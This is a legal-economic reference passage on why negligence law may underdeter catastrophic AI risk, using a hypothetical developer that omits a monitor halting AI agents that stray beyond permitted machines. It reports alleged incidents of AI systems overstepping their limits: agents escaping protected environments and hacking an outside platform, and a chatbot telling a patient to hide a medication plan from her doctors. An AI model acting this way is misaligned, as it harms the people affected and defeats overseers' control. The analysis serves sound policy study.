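# Why negligence law can underdeter catastrophic AI risk when courts award damages only for smaller harms

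## What makes an AI developer negligent, and what does it then pay?

Negligence is the branch of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that makes people and companies pay for injuries they cause by carelessness. In the United States it rests mostly on past court decisions, and it applies to AI developers without any new statute. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan called the advance regulation of the most capable AI models "anemic" and expected tort law to do most of the governing until that changes. Among tort doctrines, Ramakrishnan favoured negligence, with some additions, such as a wider duty of care where a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. There is still little law specific to AI. The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body whose summaries of the law many courts follow, began a project on AI liability in 2024.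 Mark Geistfeld, one of the project's two leaders, said then that there was not yet enough case law to summarise, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. A judge with an AI injury case would therefore start from the ordinary rules of negligence.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that carries out tasks on a customer's computers by itself. The company leaves out a monitor that would halt the agent whenever it strays beyond the machines it has permission to use. Agents occasionally stray. One overwrites a medication record at a clinic, and a patient gets the wrong dose and sues. Most stray agents do about that much damage. But the monitor would also have slightly lowered the chance of a far greater harm, in which a great many agents stray at the same time and damage, say, hospitals and power grids across a country. The patient's lawsuit does not concern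 that greater harm, which has not happened.

Both halves of the story resemble real cases, though so far these are only allegations. Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy. They allege that a chatbot drew up a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). This is ordinary harm, of a size that courts routinely handle and a developer can pay for. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four advocacy groups against five AI companies, alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of agents escaped their protected environments at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform, and that the company noticed only days later.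 The groups want a court order rather than damages, and they are not suing for negligence. Still, the incidents they list (an attempt on a university's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police) match the other half of the story, because they did limited harm but suggested that much larger harm was possible.

### The four elements and the Hand formula

To win, the patient has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached this duty by failing to take the care the law requires (due care), that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury counts as damage, meaning a kind of harm for which courts award money. Duty is seldom hard to prove when someone is physically hurt. *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009) explains that under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the ALI's summary of accident law, everyone has a duty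 of reasonable care by default, and judges should make exceptions only for a stated reason of policy or principle. Causation is harder to prove, since the patient has to show that the monitor would have prevented the wrong dose. The catastrophe matters to the question of breach, which the jury normally decides.

The best-known account of breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, six barges broke adrift in New York harbour after two men from a tug readjusted the mooring lines. One of them, the *Anna C*, ran against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak and it sank with its cargo of flour. Judge Learned Hand wrote that whether the owner was careless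 in leaving the barge unattended depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is careless if B is less than P times L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight. An attendant could have prevented the sinking but not the collision, so Hand let the owner recover all of the loss from the collision but only two thirds of the loss from the sinking.

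The Hand formula is applied to one precaution at a time. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives an example in which an accident would cost 100. The chance of an accident is 15% with no care, 10% with moderate care (which costs 3), and 8% with high care (which costs 6). Moving from no care to moderate care costs 3 and reduces expected losses by 5, so an injurer who takes no care is negligent. Moving from moderate to high care costs another 3 but reduces expected losses by only 2 more, so an injurer may stop at moderate care without being negligent, even though more accidents will happen than with high care.

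The same arithmetic applies to the missing monitor, here with figures invented for this reference. The monitor costs $6 million a year (B). Without it, the company's agents cause an average of $10 million of ordinary harm a year (H), of which the monitor would prevent $4 million (h). The monitor would also reduce the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in 50,000, which is worth $20 million a year in expectation (t). A small chance of a loss too large for the developer to pay, or for courts to deal with, is called a tail risk.

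| What the court counts | Cost of the monitor | Expected harm it would prevent | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm only | $6 million | h = $4 million | No |
| Ordinary harm and tail risk | $6 million | h + t = $24 million | Yes |

Scholars dispute how often American courts reason like this. Porat (2011), in *Misalignments in Tort Law*, cites several who found that courts rarely mention or apply the formula, and that the standard jury instructions in most states do not contain it. Geistfeld (2011), in *The Principle of Misalignment*, adds that judges in the vast majority of states tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. In his view, jurors look for proportion between burden and risk, and they may give a stranger's safety more weight than the developer's money. The dispute matters little here because, as Porat notes, the argument needs only some rough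 weighing of the burden of a precaution against the risk it would reduce. If jurors demand more care than the formula requires, a developer will be in breach more often than the table suggests, but what each injured person can recover will not change.

### Counting the catastrophe at the breach stage

The analysis depends on the court counting the tail risk when it judges breach. If the court counts only the ordinary harm, the developer in the example is not negligent and owes nothing.

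The assumption has a decent legal basis. Under section 3 of the *Restatement (Third)*, the main factors are the burden of the precaution, the foreseeable likelihood of injury, and "the foreseeable severity of any harm that may ensue". "Any harm" covers more than the harm this plaintiff suffered. Zipursky reads the section as the Hand formula put into words, with foreseeability built into both the probability and the loss. The catastrophe therefore counts if a reasonable developer would have foreseen it, even if this developer did not. Reasonable care sometimes includes finding out how likely an injury is.

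The Hand formula may be easier to apply to an AI developer than to a barge owner. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that an AI system's internal risk assessments can supply the probabilities and loss estimates the formula requires, and that plaintiffs can obtain them as evidence. A likely defence is that nobody could have foreseen the particular way an agent caused harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence and autonomous agents, rejects that defence, arguing that it misplaces responsibility when only the causal pathway was novel.

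A harder objection comes from *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), in which New York's highest court held that a plaintiff must show a wrong to herself, and that carelessness toward somebody else is not enough. A developer could argue that a court should therefore not consider a danger to the whole country when deciding one patient's case. This argument looks weak if the catastrophe would also threaten the patient, but stronger if the people at risk are far away. If a court accepted it, the first line of the table would apply again.

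### What the developer pays

If the patient wins, the usual remedy is compensatory damages, which cover the plaintiff's losses, such as medical bills, lost earnings, and pain and suffering. If the wrong dose cost the patient $400,000, the award is $400,000, even if the jury had a much larger catastrophe in mind when it found breach. Courts can sometimes add punitive damages, but only for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness. Geistfeld attributes the gap between the risk considered at breach and the compensatory award to how courts measure loss. They base the standard of care on the foreseeable losses of a whole category of people, but the award on one person's loss.

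That ceiling need not distort the developer's incentives. Others hurt by stray agents can also sue, and if they all win, their awards add up to the total ordinary harm. Damages would likewise cover the harm from a catastrophe if its victims could collect in full. The problem arises when a loss counts toward the finding of breach but the developer never pays damages for it, for instance because it would be unable to.

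Porat, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, calls this mismatch a misalignment. His "alignment principle", which is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human intentions, holds that the risks courts count in setting due care are the same risks for which they award damages. In his example, an injurer creates an expected harm of 10 to a neighbour's property and could remove it by spending 7. Skipping the precaution is negligent, because 7 is less than 10, and exposes the injurer to expected damages of 10, so the injurer takes the precaution. If courts still count the full 10 in judging breach but make the injurer pay for only half the harm, expected damages fall to 5, and a purely self-interested injurer will skip the precaution and save 2.

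Porat then gives the case closest to the AI developer's. Half of the expected harm of 10 is now emotional harm, for which courts rarely award damages, and the other half is recoverable. If the court counts the emotional harm when deciding breach, the injurer is careless but expects to pay only 5. If the court leaves it out, the injurer is not careless, because the precaution costs 7 and would prevent only 5 in recoverable harm. Porat says he does not know which of these courts do. He also thinks this kind of misalignment between the standard of care and damages can be defended, since emotional harm is expensive to prove and easy to fake. His figures imply, though he does not say so, that the injurer skips the precaution either way. Lowering the standard of care to match the damages would remove the misalignment but would not help the victims. An AI developer is in much the same position when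 the harm left out of damages is a catastrophe.

Porat calls the resulting underdeterrence severe, partly because it occurs even when nobody makes a mistake. Damages that are too low make carelessness cheaper even if every court sets the standard of care correctly and every injurer knows exactly what it is. Damages that are too high do little to distort incentives, because an injurer who takes due care owes nothing. They lead to excessive caution only when injurers fear that a court will misjudge their care. Porat gives the example of a driver in a poor neighbourhood. Courts require the same care there as anywhere, including precautions costing up to 10. But they base awards partly on lost income, so the driver's expected liability is only 5, and the driver will spend no more than 5 on care. Porat adds that ordinary judicial errors are scattered, whereas a misalignment between required care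 and damages is part of the doctrine, and nearly all courts follow it. Injurers can therefore plan on damages being too low.

One of Porat's other misalignments could leave the patient with nothing. Courts award damages only for harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. In the textbook case, which Zipursky retells, a father hands a child a loaded gun and the child drops it on somebody's foot. The father was careless because the gun might go off, so he does not pay for the injured foot. In the table, the monitor is worth its cost only because of the tail risk, so the developer could argue that the wrong dose, like the injured foot, did not result from the risk that made its conduct careless. Porat finds that courts do often treat only the unusual risk as the careless one and refuse to compensate for the ordinary one. He thinks they are wrong, because both risks went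 into the total that made the precaution worth taking. That seems right for the monitor, which would have prevented wrong doses as well as catastrophes, whereas unloading the gun would not have protected the foot. But a developer that won this argument would pay even less than its ordinary claims.

A misalignment does not always change behaviour. *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* (2012), a critical response to Porat, observes that expected damages of 5 are enough to make a rational injurer take a precaution that costs 3, but not one that costs 6. Porat concedes this point for cheap precautions. On his figures, the problem therefore arises with precautions that cost between 5 and 10, which are worth taking but cost more than the expected damages.

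### Is misalignment a defect?

Geistfeld replied to Porat in the same journal, arguing that misalignment between duty and damages is normal in negligence law and has a good reason. He grants that a court can award damages only for harms within the developer's duty, but argues that it need not value a harm equally when defining the duty and when awarding damages. His main example is wrongful death. The duty of care covers the risk of killing someone, but most states award nothing for the victim's own loss of life, because money cannot compensate the dead. As a result, awards do not reflect how much worse death is than other injuries. In New York City between 1984 and 1993, the average jury verdict was over $1 million for a wrongful death, over $3 million for brain damage and over $500,000 for a herniated disc.

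In Geistfeld's view, this makes sense because preventing such injuries matters more than paying for them. If the two stages matched perfectly, a company could choose to be careless and pay the compensation, which he thinks the duty of care forbids. He accepts that low compensatory damages weaken the financial incentive to comply, and he relies on punitive damages and criminal liability to make up for this when a company breaches its duty in bad faith.

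Porat agreed that wrongful death is a misalignment but disputed nearly all the conclusions Geistfeld drew from it. He considered death a special case because the main victim cannot be paid, and he noted that some jurisdictions narrow the gap by compensating for the income of the lost years or for the survivors' grief. He could not see how misalignment could be a principle, as if it had value for its own sake. He also denied that punitive damages or criminal liability serve as a backstop in practice, because courts do not routinely impose either in any of the misalignments he studied.

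*Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* argues that the elements of negligence exist to justify giving the victim a claim against the injurer, so a mismatch that produces too few precautions is not a failing of tort law as such. That may be right, but it concerns the purpose of tort law and does not affect a developer's decision whether to buy the monitor. Geistfeld's backstop would affect that decision if it worked reliably. Porat's doubts about it seem more serious for a tail risk than for wrongful death, because a bereaved family can at least bring a claim worth something like a million dollars, while nobody can bring a claim for a catastrophe that has not occurred.

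## Why would a catastrophe be missing from the developer's expected bill?

A developer that expects to pay a catastrophe's victims in full will count that cost beforehand, even though nobody can sue until the catastrophe happens. In Shavell's example, a person indifferent to risk treats a 10% chance of having to pay $100,000 like a certain payment of $10,000. If the victims in the running example could collect the whole $1 trillion, leaving out the monitor would add t, or $20 million a year, to the developer's expected damages. The developer would then have ample reason to spend $6 million on the monitor, even if the clinic patient's award stayed at $400,000.

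*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economic theory, shows that damages equal to the harm give the right incentives even when the harm varies from one accident to the next. The awards range from small to enormous, but they average out to the expected harm.

If a developer already expects to pay for a catastrophe, courts that also charge for it in ordinary suits would count it twice. Suppose courts raised ordinary awards by a total of $20 million a year to reflect the tail risk, while the developer also expected to pay for the catastrophe itself. The tail risk would cost the developer $40 million a year, and the developer might spend nearly that much to remove an expected harm of $20 million a year. Shavell warns that damages above the harm lead to excessive care and too little activity under strict liability, where an injurer pays for the harm it causes whether or not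 it was careless. Under negligence, as Porat noted, this problem arises only when injurers fear that a court will misjudge their care.

Shavell recognises a fairly general exception for injurers who sometimes escape liability. If a firm dumps toxic waste at night and victims can trace it only one time in four, the firm should pay four times the harm each time they trace it. So the case for charging developers more than the harm in ordinary suits depends on developers not paying in full for a catastrophe.

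### The judgment-proof problem

The most familiar reason is lack of money. Economists call an injurer judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability just like one that creates $30,000, since either would take everything. Shavell also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Because the utility can lose only $100 million, it may build a plant that is not worth the risk, and it may spend too little on safety once the plant is built.

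Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L the loss. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, an injurer whose assets A are less than L will minimise x + p(x)A instead, so it takes less care than is best for society, and the smaller its assets, the less care it takes.

Shavell found the problem milder under negligence, because taking due care removes the liability altogether instead of only making it less likely. In his earlier example, spending 3 on moderate care cuts the chance of losing 100 from 15% to 10%. By this reference's calculation, an injurer under strict liability will choose moderate care only if its assets exceed 60, because only then does the 5-point reduction lower its expected liability by more than 3. Under negligence, moderate care removes the full 15% chance of losing its assets, so assets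 of just over 20 are enough. Negligence can therefore work well on an injurer that could pay only a quarter of the loss. But a developer with $50 billion facing a $1 trillion catastrophe could pay only a twentieth, and an injurer in Shavell's example with that little would take no care under either rule.

Suppose a precaution cuts the yearly chance of a disaster by q, and the developer can pay at most A. If the loss is larger than A, the precaution saves the developer q × A a year in expected liability, rather than q times the loss. For example, if q is 1 in 10,000, the loss is $1 trillion and A is $50 billion (figures invented for this reference), the precaution prevents $100 million of expected loss a year but saves the developer only $5 million. A developer that cares only about liability will reject the precaution at any price between those two figures. The monitor cuts the chance by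 only 1 in 50,000, so it saves the developer $1 million a year, against a t of $20 million.

Under the formula, the developer's expected bill also stops growing with the size of the disaster once the harm exceeds A. A precaution that would shrink a $1 trillion disaster to $500 billion saves this developer nothing.

### Cash and insurance

Anthropic's finances are better known than most developers' because it published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. According to the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports a net loss of about $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as the company's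 stock rose, and that cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion.

If Anthropic could pay out the whole $131 billion, the precaution that cuts the yearly chance of disaster by 1 in 10,000 would save it $13.1 million a year, still far below $100 million. Victims might not get all of that money. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and in a bankruptcy its suppliers would probably claim alongside the victims. A developer can also deliberately reduce A by putting risky work in a subsidiary with few assets.

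Insurance could make A larger, but probably not by much. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also concedes that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies have legal reasons to mention every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so these warnings should not be read as estimates. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller bill, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

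Less information is available about OpenAI. The press report *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* cites people familiar with OpenAI's insurance policy who said it covered up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Another person said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss. In the formula, that much cover would add $30,000 a year to what the precaution saves.

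Developers also have a weak motive to buy more insurance. If the person in Shavell's example, who has $30,000, bought full cover against a $100,000 liability, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses the victims would otherwise bear. A large policy would improve the developer's incentives only if the insurer could see how careful the developer was and set the premium accordingly. Shavell expected insurers to be able to do this for safety devices, which are easy to check, but not for precautions such as a utility's training of its operators. An insurer could presumably verify that a developer had installed a monitor more easily than it could judge whether the monitor would stop a great many agents at once.

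The supply of insurance is also a problem. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes insurers as pulling back from AI and proposes policies to build up the market. A law requiring developers to buy insurance would overcome their reluctance, but it would not by itself give insurers the capacity they lack.

### When victims cannot prove their case, or have no court to go to

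Even a developer with enough money may never have to pay. Under the rule of but-for causation, each victim must show that the injury would not have happened if the developer had taken due care. For the clinic patient, the evidence may be a log on one computer. After a mass disaster, the logs may be gone, and the harm may have involved AI agents from several companies, some of them directed by criminals.

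Courts normally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the loss. Shavell observes that an injurer has no motive to reduce the risk if it knows that the probability that it caused the loss will always fall below 50%. If agents from three developers were equally likely to have started a blackout, each developer's probability would be one third, and none of them would pay. Courts have sometimes made each defendant pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. Under that rule, each developer would owe a third of the loss. Shavell shows that this can restore the right incentives if the court can work out the probabilities. Doing so seems difficult when the disaster is the first of its kind.

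Some legal doctrines could reduce the bill further. Courts sometimes limit or refuse damages because nobody could have expected so large a loss or so unusual an accident. Shavell objects that such limits make expected damages lower than expected harm, which leads to too little care. He adds that any accident looks extraordinarily unlikely if described in enough detail. A developer facing claims for a trillion dollars would surely invoke these doctrines.

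Economists used to treat injurers who cannot pay and injurers who are never held liable as one problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating them in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. If victims have an even chance of proving their case, the $5 million that the precaution saves falls to $2.5 million, and making the developer richer does not improve the victims' odds. The remedies also differ. A court can quadruple the damages of a solvent polluter that usually escapes detection, but doing the same to a developer that is already paying everything it has would achieve nothing. Courts would have to add any extra damages in cases where the developer can still afford them, which is the idea behind the punitive damages that Weil (2024) proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

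In the worst disasters, the developer would pay nothing, however large A is, because no court would be functioning or nobody would be left to sue. Weil thinks that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios too catastrophic for compensation to be feasible. That is a forecast, and someone who thinks human extinction very unlikely could reasonably believe that most of the expected harm comes from disasters that courts would survive. But Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Developers' own staff and shareholders would also die in an extinction, which gives them a reason for caution apart from damages. They might still take too little care if they weighed only their own lives.

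### What a trillion-dollar valuation changes

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is more than the entire loss in the running example, but a company with that valuation could still be judgment-proof.

It would be a mistake to treat the company's market value as money available to victims. They can collect only what the company has or can raise after the disaster, and the market value mostly reflects profits that investors expect in the future. The company could raise money by selling new shares, but few investors would want them after its agents had damaged hospitals and power grids across a country. The listing did bring in cash through a base offering of about $81 billion, although Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration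 Statement* (2026) specifies that the company receives nothing from shares sold by existing holders. Even if the company had received all $81 billion on top of the $131 billion, it could pay only about a fifth of a $1 trillion loss.

The valuation matters a great deal for the company's incentives, however. Shareholders who lose $1.75 trillion are equally badly off whether the money goes to victims or disappears. If a disaster would wipe out the company, a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of one by 1 in 10,000 is worth $175 million a year to shareholders, more than the $100 million of outside harm it prevents. The monitor would be worth $35 million a year to them and costs only $6 million. On these figures, which are this reference's own, shareholders should want the monitor even if nobody ever sued.

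The prospect of losing the company's value seems to seriously limit the argument that developers will neglect catastrophic risk, but only if the disaster would destroy that value. If nobody can trace the disaster to the developer, its shares may keep much of their value. The prospect also does not help with disasters whose harm far exceeds the company's value, or with developers worth $50 billion rather than $1.75 trillion. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* warns that some foreseeable harms would bankrupt even the richest developers.

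A high valuation also makes some precautions more expensive. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that delaying or restricting a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, EconoTimes reports. If a delay reduced the company's value by one ten-thousandth, it would cost shareholders $175 million, as much as they would gain in a year from the precaution above. The monitor doesn't have this problem because its price is fixed at $6 million, but a safeguard that holds back a release might have it.

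The shareholders with the most money at stake also don't necessarily control the company. According to Anthropic, a company owned by its founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and no claim on profits. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. They could therefore choose precautions that cost the company more than they save it. A developer run purely for profit would have less reason to do so, particularly if its own value is small compared with the harm it could cause.

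## When is it cheaper to skip a justified precaution and pay the claims?

The monitor costs $6 million a year, and a developer that left it out would owe $10 million a year if every victim of ordinary harm sued and won. On these figures, the developer will buy the monitor even if it expects to pay nothing for a catastrophe. If the price rose above $10 million, the developer would save money by skipping the monitor and paying the claims, even if the reduced risk of catastrophe still made the monitor worth buying for society.

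Larger figures, also invented, make this easier to see and replace the earlier ones from here on. Suppose the developer has grown, and that without a monitor its agents cause $40 million of ordinary harm a year (H). The monitor it now needs would prevent $10 million of that (h). It would also cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, which is worth $100 million a year in expectation (t). The monitor's cost (B) can vary.

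Suppose also that the developer cares only about what it spends on the monitor and on damages, and that it knows exactly what care the courts require. All its ordinary victims sue, and courts award them only compensatory damages. Finally, suppose the developer pays nothing for a catastrophe, although in reality it might lose everything it has.

### The price range in which negligence law fails

The monitor is worth its cost to society if B is less than h + t, which is $110 million here. Both h and t include only harm that the monitor would prevent. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar 2000), a survey of the economic literature, illustrates this with *City of Piqua v. Morris* (1918). The defendant had taken too few precautions against floods, but the flood that came was so severe that proper precautions would not have withstood it. Only the chance of moderate floods therefore counts in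 favour of flood defences. Similarly, if the monitor could do nothing about agents that criminals had stolen and were running elsewhere, t would exclude any catastrophes those agents caused, however likely they were.

A court that counts the tail risk will find breach under the same condition, B less than h + t, so up to this point the law requires what society should want.

The developer makes a different comparison. If it buys the monitor, it spends B and owes no damages, because it has taken due care. If it skips the monitor, it saves B and expects to pay D. It will therefore skip the monitor when B is greater than D, and a monitor that is worth its cost will go unbought whenever

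D < B < h + t.

If D is at least as large as h + t, no price satisfies both inequalities, and the developer buys every monitor worth its price. If D is smaller, negligence law fails to make the developer buy monitors priced between D and h + t.

Shavell gives an example of such a range. An injurer who takes no care has a 10% chance of causing an accident. The loss is 100 in 80% of accidents and 500 in the other 20%, so the expected loss is 18, and a precaution that removes the risk is justified if it costs less than that. If courts limit damages for the larger accident to 100, expected damages fall to 10, and the injurer will skip justified precautions that cost between 10 and 18. The AI developer's case is more extreme, because the developer pays none of the larger loss, while Shavell's injurer still pays a fifth of it.

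### Three prices for the monitor

D depends on which injuries a negligent developer must pay for. In the standard economic model, the developer pays for all the ordinary harm its agents cause, including the $30 million that would have happened even with the monitor. D therefore equals H, or $40 million.

This assumption is hard to reconcile with but-for causation, which should limit what the developer pays to injuries the monitor would have prevented. Ben-Shahar observes that most economic models of negligence have made the assumption anyway, although the legal scholars Mark Grady and Marcel Kahan have shown that it fits neither the law nor the theory of good incentives. It is more realistic when courts cannot tell which injuries the precaution would have prevented. Shavell gives the example of a speeding driver, who will pay for every accident they cause if the court cannot tell which ones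 would have happened at a lawful speed. The developer may be in the same position if nobody can work out which stray agents the monitor would have halted.

The table shows what the developer does at three prices for the monitor, depending on whether courts count or ignore the tail risk when judging breach. At all three prices, the monitor's benefits to society justify its cost.

| Yearly cost of the monitor | Courts count the tail risk | Courts ignore the tail risk |
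|---|---|---|
| $8 million | Required, and the developer buys it | Required, and the developer buys it |
| $25 million | Required, and the developer buys it | Not required, so the developer skips it and owes nothing |
| $60 million | Required, but the developer skips it and pays $40 million | Not required, so the developer skips it and owes nothing |

If the monitor costs $8 million, the tail risk makes no difference. The monitor costs less than the $10 million of ordinary harm it would prevent, so even a court that ignores catastrophes will require it, and the developer would rather spend $8 million than pay $40 million in claims.

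If the monitor costs $25 million, whether the developer buys it depends on whether the court counts the tail risk. A court that ignores the tail risk will count only $10 million of prevented harm and will not find the developer negligent for going without the monitor. As Shavell notes, injurers do not buy even a cheap and effective safety device if they know that courts will not find them negligent for lacking it. A court that counts the tail risk will require the monitor, and the developer will buy it to avoid paying $40 million. Misalignment is harmless at this price because the developer takes the right precaution even though it never pays for the catastrophe.

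If the monitor costs $60 million a year, the developer saves $20 million a year by being negligent. Society loses $50 million a year, because the monitor would prevent $110 million of harm. With the monitor, ordinary victims would suffer $30 million of harm a year and recover nothing, because the developer would not be negligent, whereas without it they suffer $40 million and recover all of it. To the extent that money can compensate for their injuries, they are better off with a negligent developer, and the whole loss falls on the people whom a catastrophe would hurt. Ordinary victims therefore have little financial reason to press for the monitor, either in settlement talks or in public.

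Counting the tail risk thus changes whether the developer buys the monitor only if the monitor costs between $10 million and $40 million. Below $10 million, courts would require it because of the ordinary harm alone. Between $40 million and $110 million, the monitor is worth having, but the developer will skip it whether or not courts count the tail risk. In that range, counting the tail risk still determines whether the ordinary victims get their $40 million. It could also lead the developer to run fewer agents, since the developer would have to pay for the harm they do. Shavell makes the same point about injurers who expect courts to find them negligent some of the time.

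### The liability jump

The developer would spend $25 million on a monitor that prevents only $10 million of the harm the developer pays for because liability for negligence is all or nothing. In Shavell's illustration, driving is careful at speeds up to 50 miles an hour and negligent at anything faster. A driver who speeds up from 50 to 51 goes from owing nothing for accidents to owing damages for every accident they cause. This sudden rise in expected damages is the liability jump.

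Buying the monitor reduces the damages the developer owes from $40 million to nothing. The $40 million includes $10 million for harm that the monitor prevents and $30 million for harm that happens regardless. The tail risk adds nothing to the damages in either case. Its only effect is to make due care require the monitor, so the developer is willing to pay up to $40 million for it.

The standard proof that negligence law works uses the same feature. Suppose courts set due care at x*, the level of spending that minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected loss. An injurer who spends less than x* pays for its care and for all the harm, or x + p(x)L in expectation. By the definition of x*, that is at least x* + p(x*)L. An injurer who takes due care pays only x*, so due care is always cheaper, by at least p(x*)L, the expected harm that remains even with due care.

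The proof depends on the injurer paying for all the harm. In the running example, a developer that also paid for catastrophes would owe at least $140 million a year without the monitor, with $40 million for ordinary harm and $100 million for the tail risk. The monitor is worth at most $110 million, so this developer would buy it whenever it was justified and save at least $30 million. Excluding the catastrophe from damages reduces what the developer owes by $100 million. The $30 million saving offsets part of that reduction, which leaves a $70 million range, from $40 million to $110 million, in which the developer skips a justified monitor. On this reference's reading of the model, the developer will buy every justified monitor only if H − h is at least as large as t, meaning that the ordinary harm the monitor cannot prevent is at least as large as the tail risk it can.

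In Porat's example of the neighbour's property, the precaution removed all the expected harm. With no remaining harm to offset the reduction, halving the damages was enough to make the injurer skip a precaution that cost 7.

Full compensation is enough to induce injurers to take due care, but because of the jump, somewhat lower damages may be enough too. Arlen (1998), in *Tort Damages*, credits this finding to Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*. The developer would still buy an $8 million monitor if it expected to pay for only a little over a fifth of the ordinary harm, but it would buy a $25 million monitor only if it expected to pay for more than five eighths. If only half of the victims sued and won, D would be $20 million and the developer would skip the $25 million monitor. Damages can therefore fall further below the harm before the developer skips a cheap precaution than before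 it skips an expensive one. Arlen adds that this margin disappears if but-for causation removes the jump, as Grady and Kahan argue it does.

A developer that decides to be negligent still has a reason to keep its ordinary claims down. Shavell considers injurers who know that courts will demand more care than is worthwhile. If the standard is high enough, they ignore it, pay for the harm they cause, and take whatever care saves them more than it costs. That outcome is good when the standard is too high, but not in the case of the $60 million monitor, where the standard is right and the damages are too low.

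Suppose the developer could instead buy a simpler monitor for $3 million a year, which would prevent the same $10 million of ordinary harm but do nothing if many agents strayed at once. A developer that skipped the full monitor would buy the simple one and pay for the remaining $30 million of harm, for a total of $33 million. It would therefore spend at most $33 million on the full monitor, down from $40 million. By this reference's calculation, a cheap safeguard against everyday accidents can make a developer less willing to buy protection against a catastrophe. The developer would also look safer, because its agents would injure fewer people day to day.

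### When liability is too narrow

Leaving the catastrophe out of damages is one case of a more general problem, which Shavell (1980) first formalized in *An Analysis of Causation and the Scope of Liability in the Law of Torts*. Shavell defines the scope of liability as the set of circumstances in which a court can hold an injurer liable for harm that has occurred. Courts may draw it so narrowly that it excludes some harm the injurer could have prevented, or so broadly that it includes harm the injurer could have done nothing about.

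In Ben-Shahar's summary, an injurer facing too narrow a scope of liability under the negligence rule "may (but not necessarily)" take too little care. The injurer does so only if due care costs more than the damages that remain within that scope. In the running example, the scope excludes the catastrophe in both cases, but the developer still buys the $25 million monitor and refuses only the $60 million one.

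Under strict liability the same exclusion would weaken deterrence more, because buying the monitor would not end the developer's liability. The developer would pay $40 million for ordinary harm without the monitor and $30 million with it. The monitor would save it only $10 million in damages, so it would not buy one for $25 million. Negligence law does better here because the court can consider the risk of catastrophe when it judges the precaution, even if it never awards damages for one.

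Some exclusions do no harm under either rule. In *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899), another of Ben-Shahar's cases, a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. At a proper speed, the streetcar would not yet have reached that spot, so in a sense the speeding caused the accident. But a fast streetcar is no more likely than a slow one to meet a falling tree. Making the operator pay for such accidents would give it no reason to slow down, so courts can safely exclude them. The monitor, however, would make the AI catastrophe less likely, so excluding that harm is not safe. It removes ten elevenths of the monitor's benefit from the developer's calculation, and only the jump can make up for that.

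### Does it matter whether the carelessness caused the harm?

The developer will buy a $25 million monitor only if it has to pay for $30 million of harm that the monitor would not have prevented. Making the developer pay for that harm looks like a mistake to a lawyer, but some founders of the economic analysis of law thought it hardly mattered.

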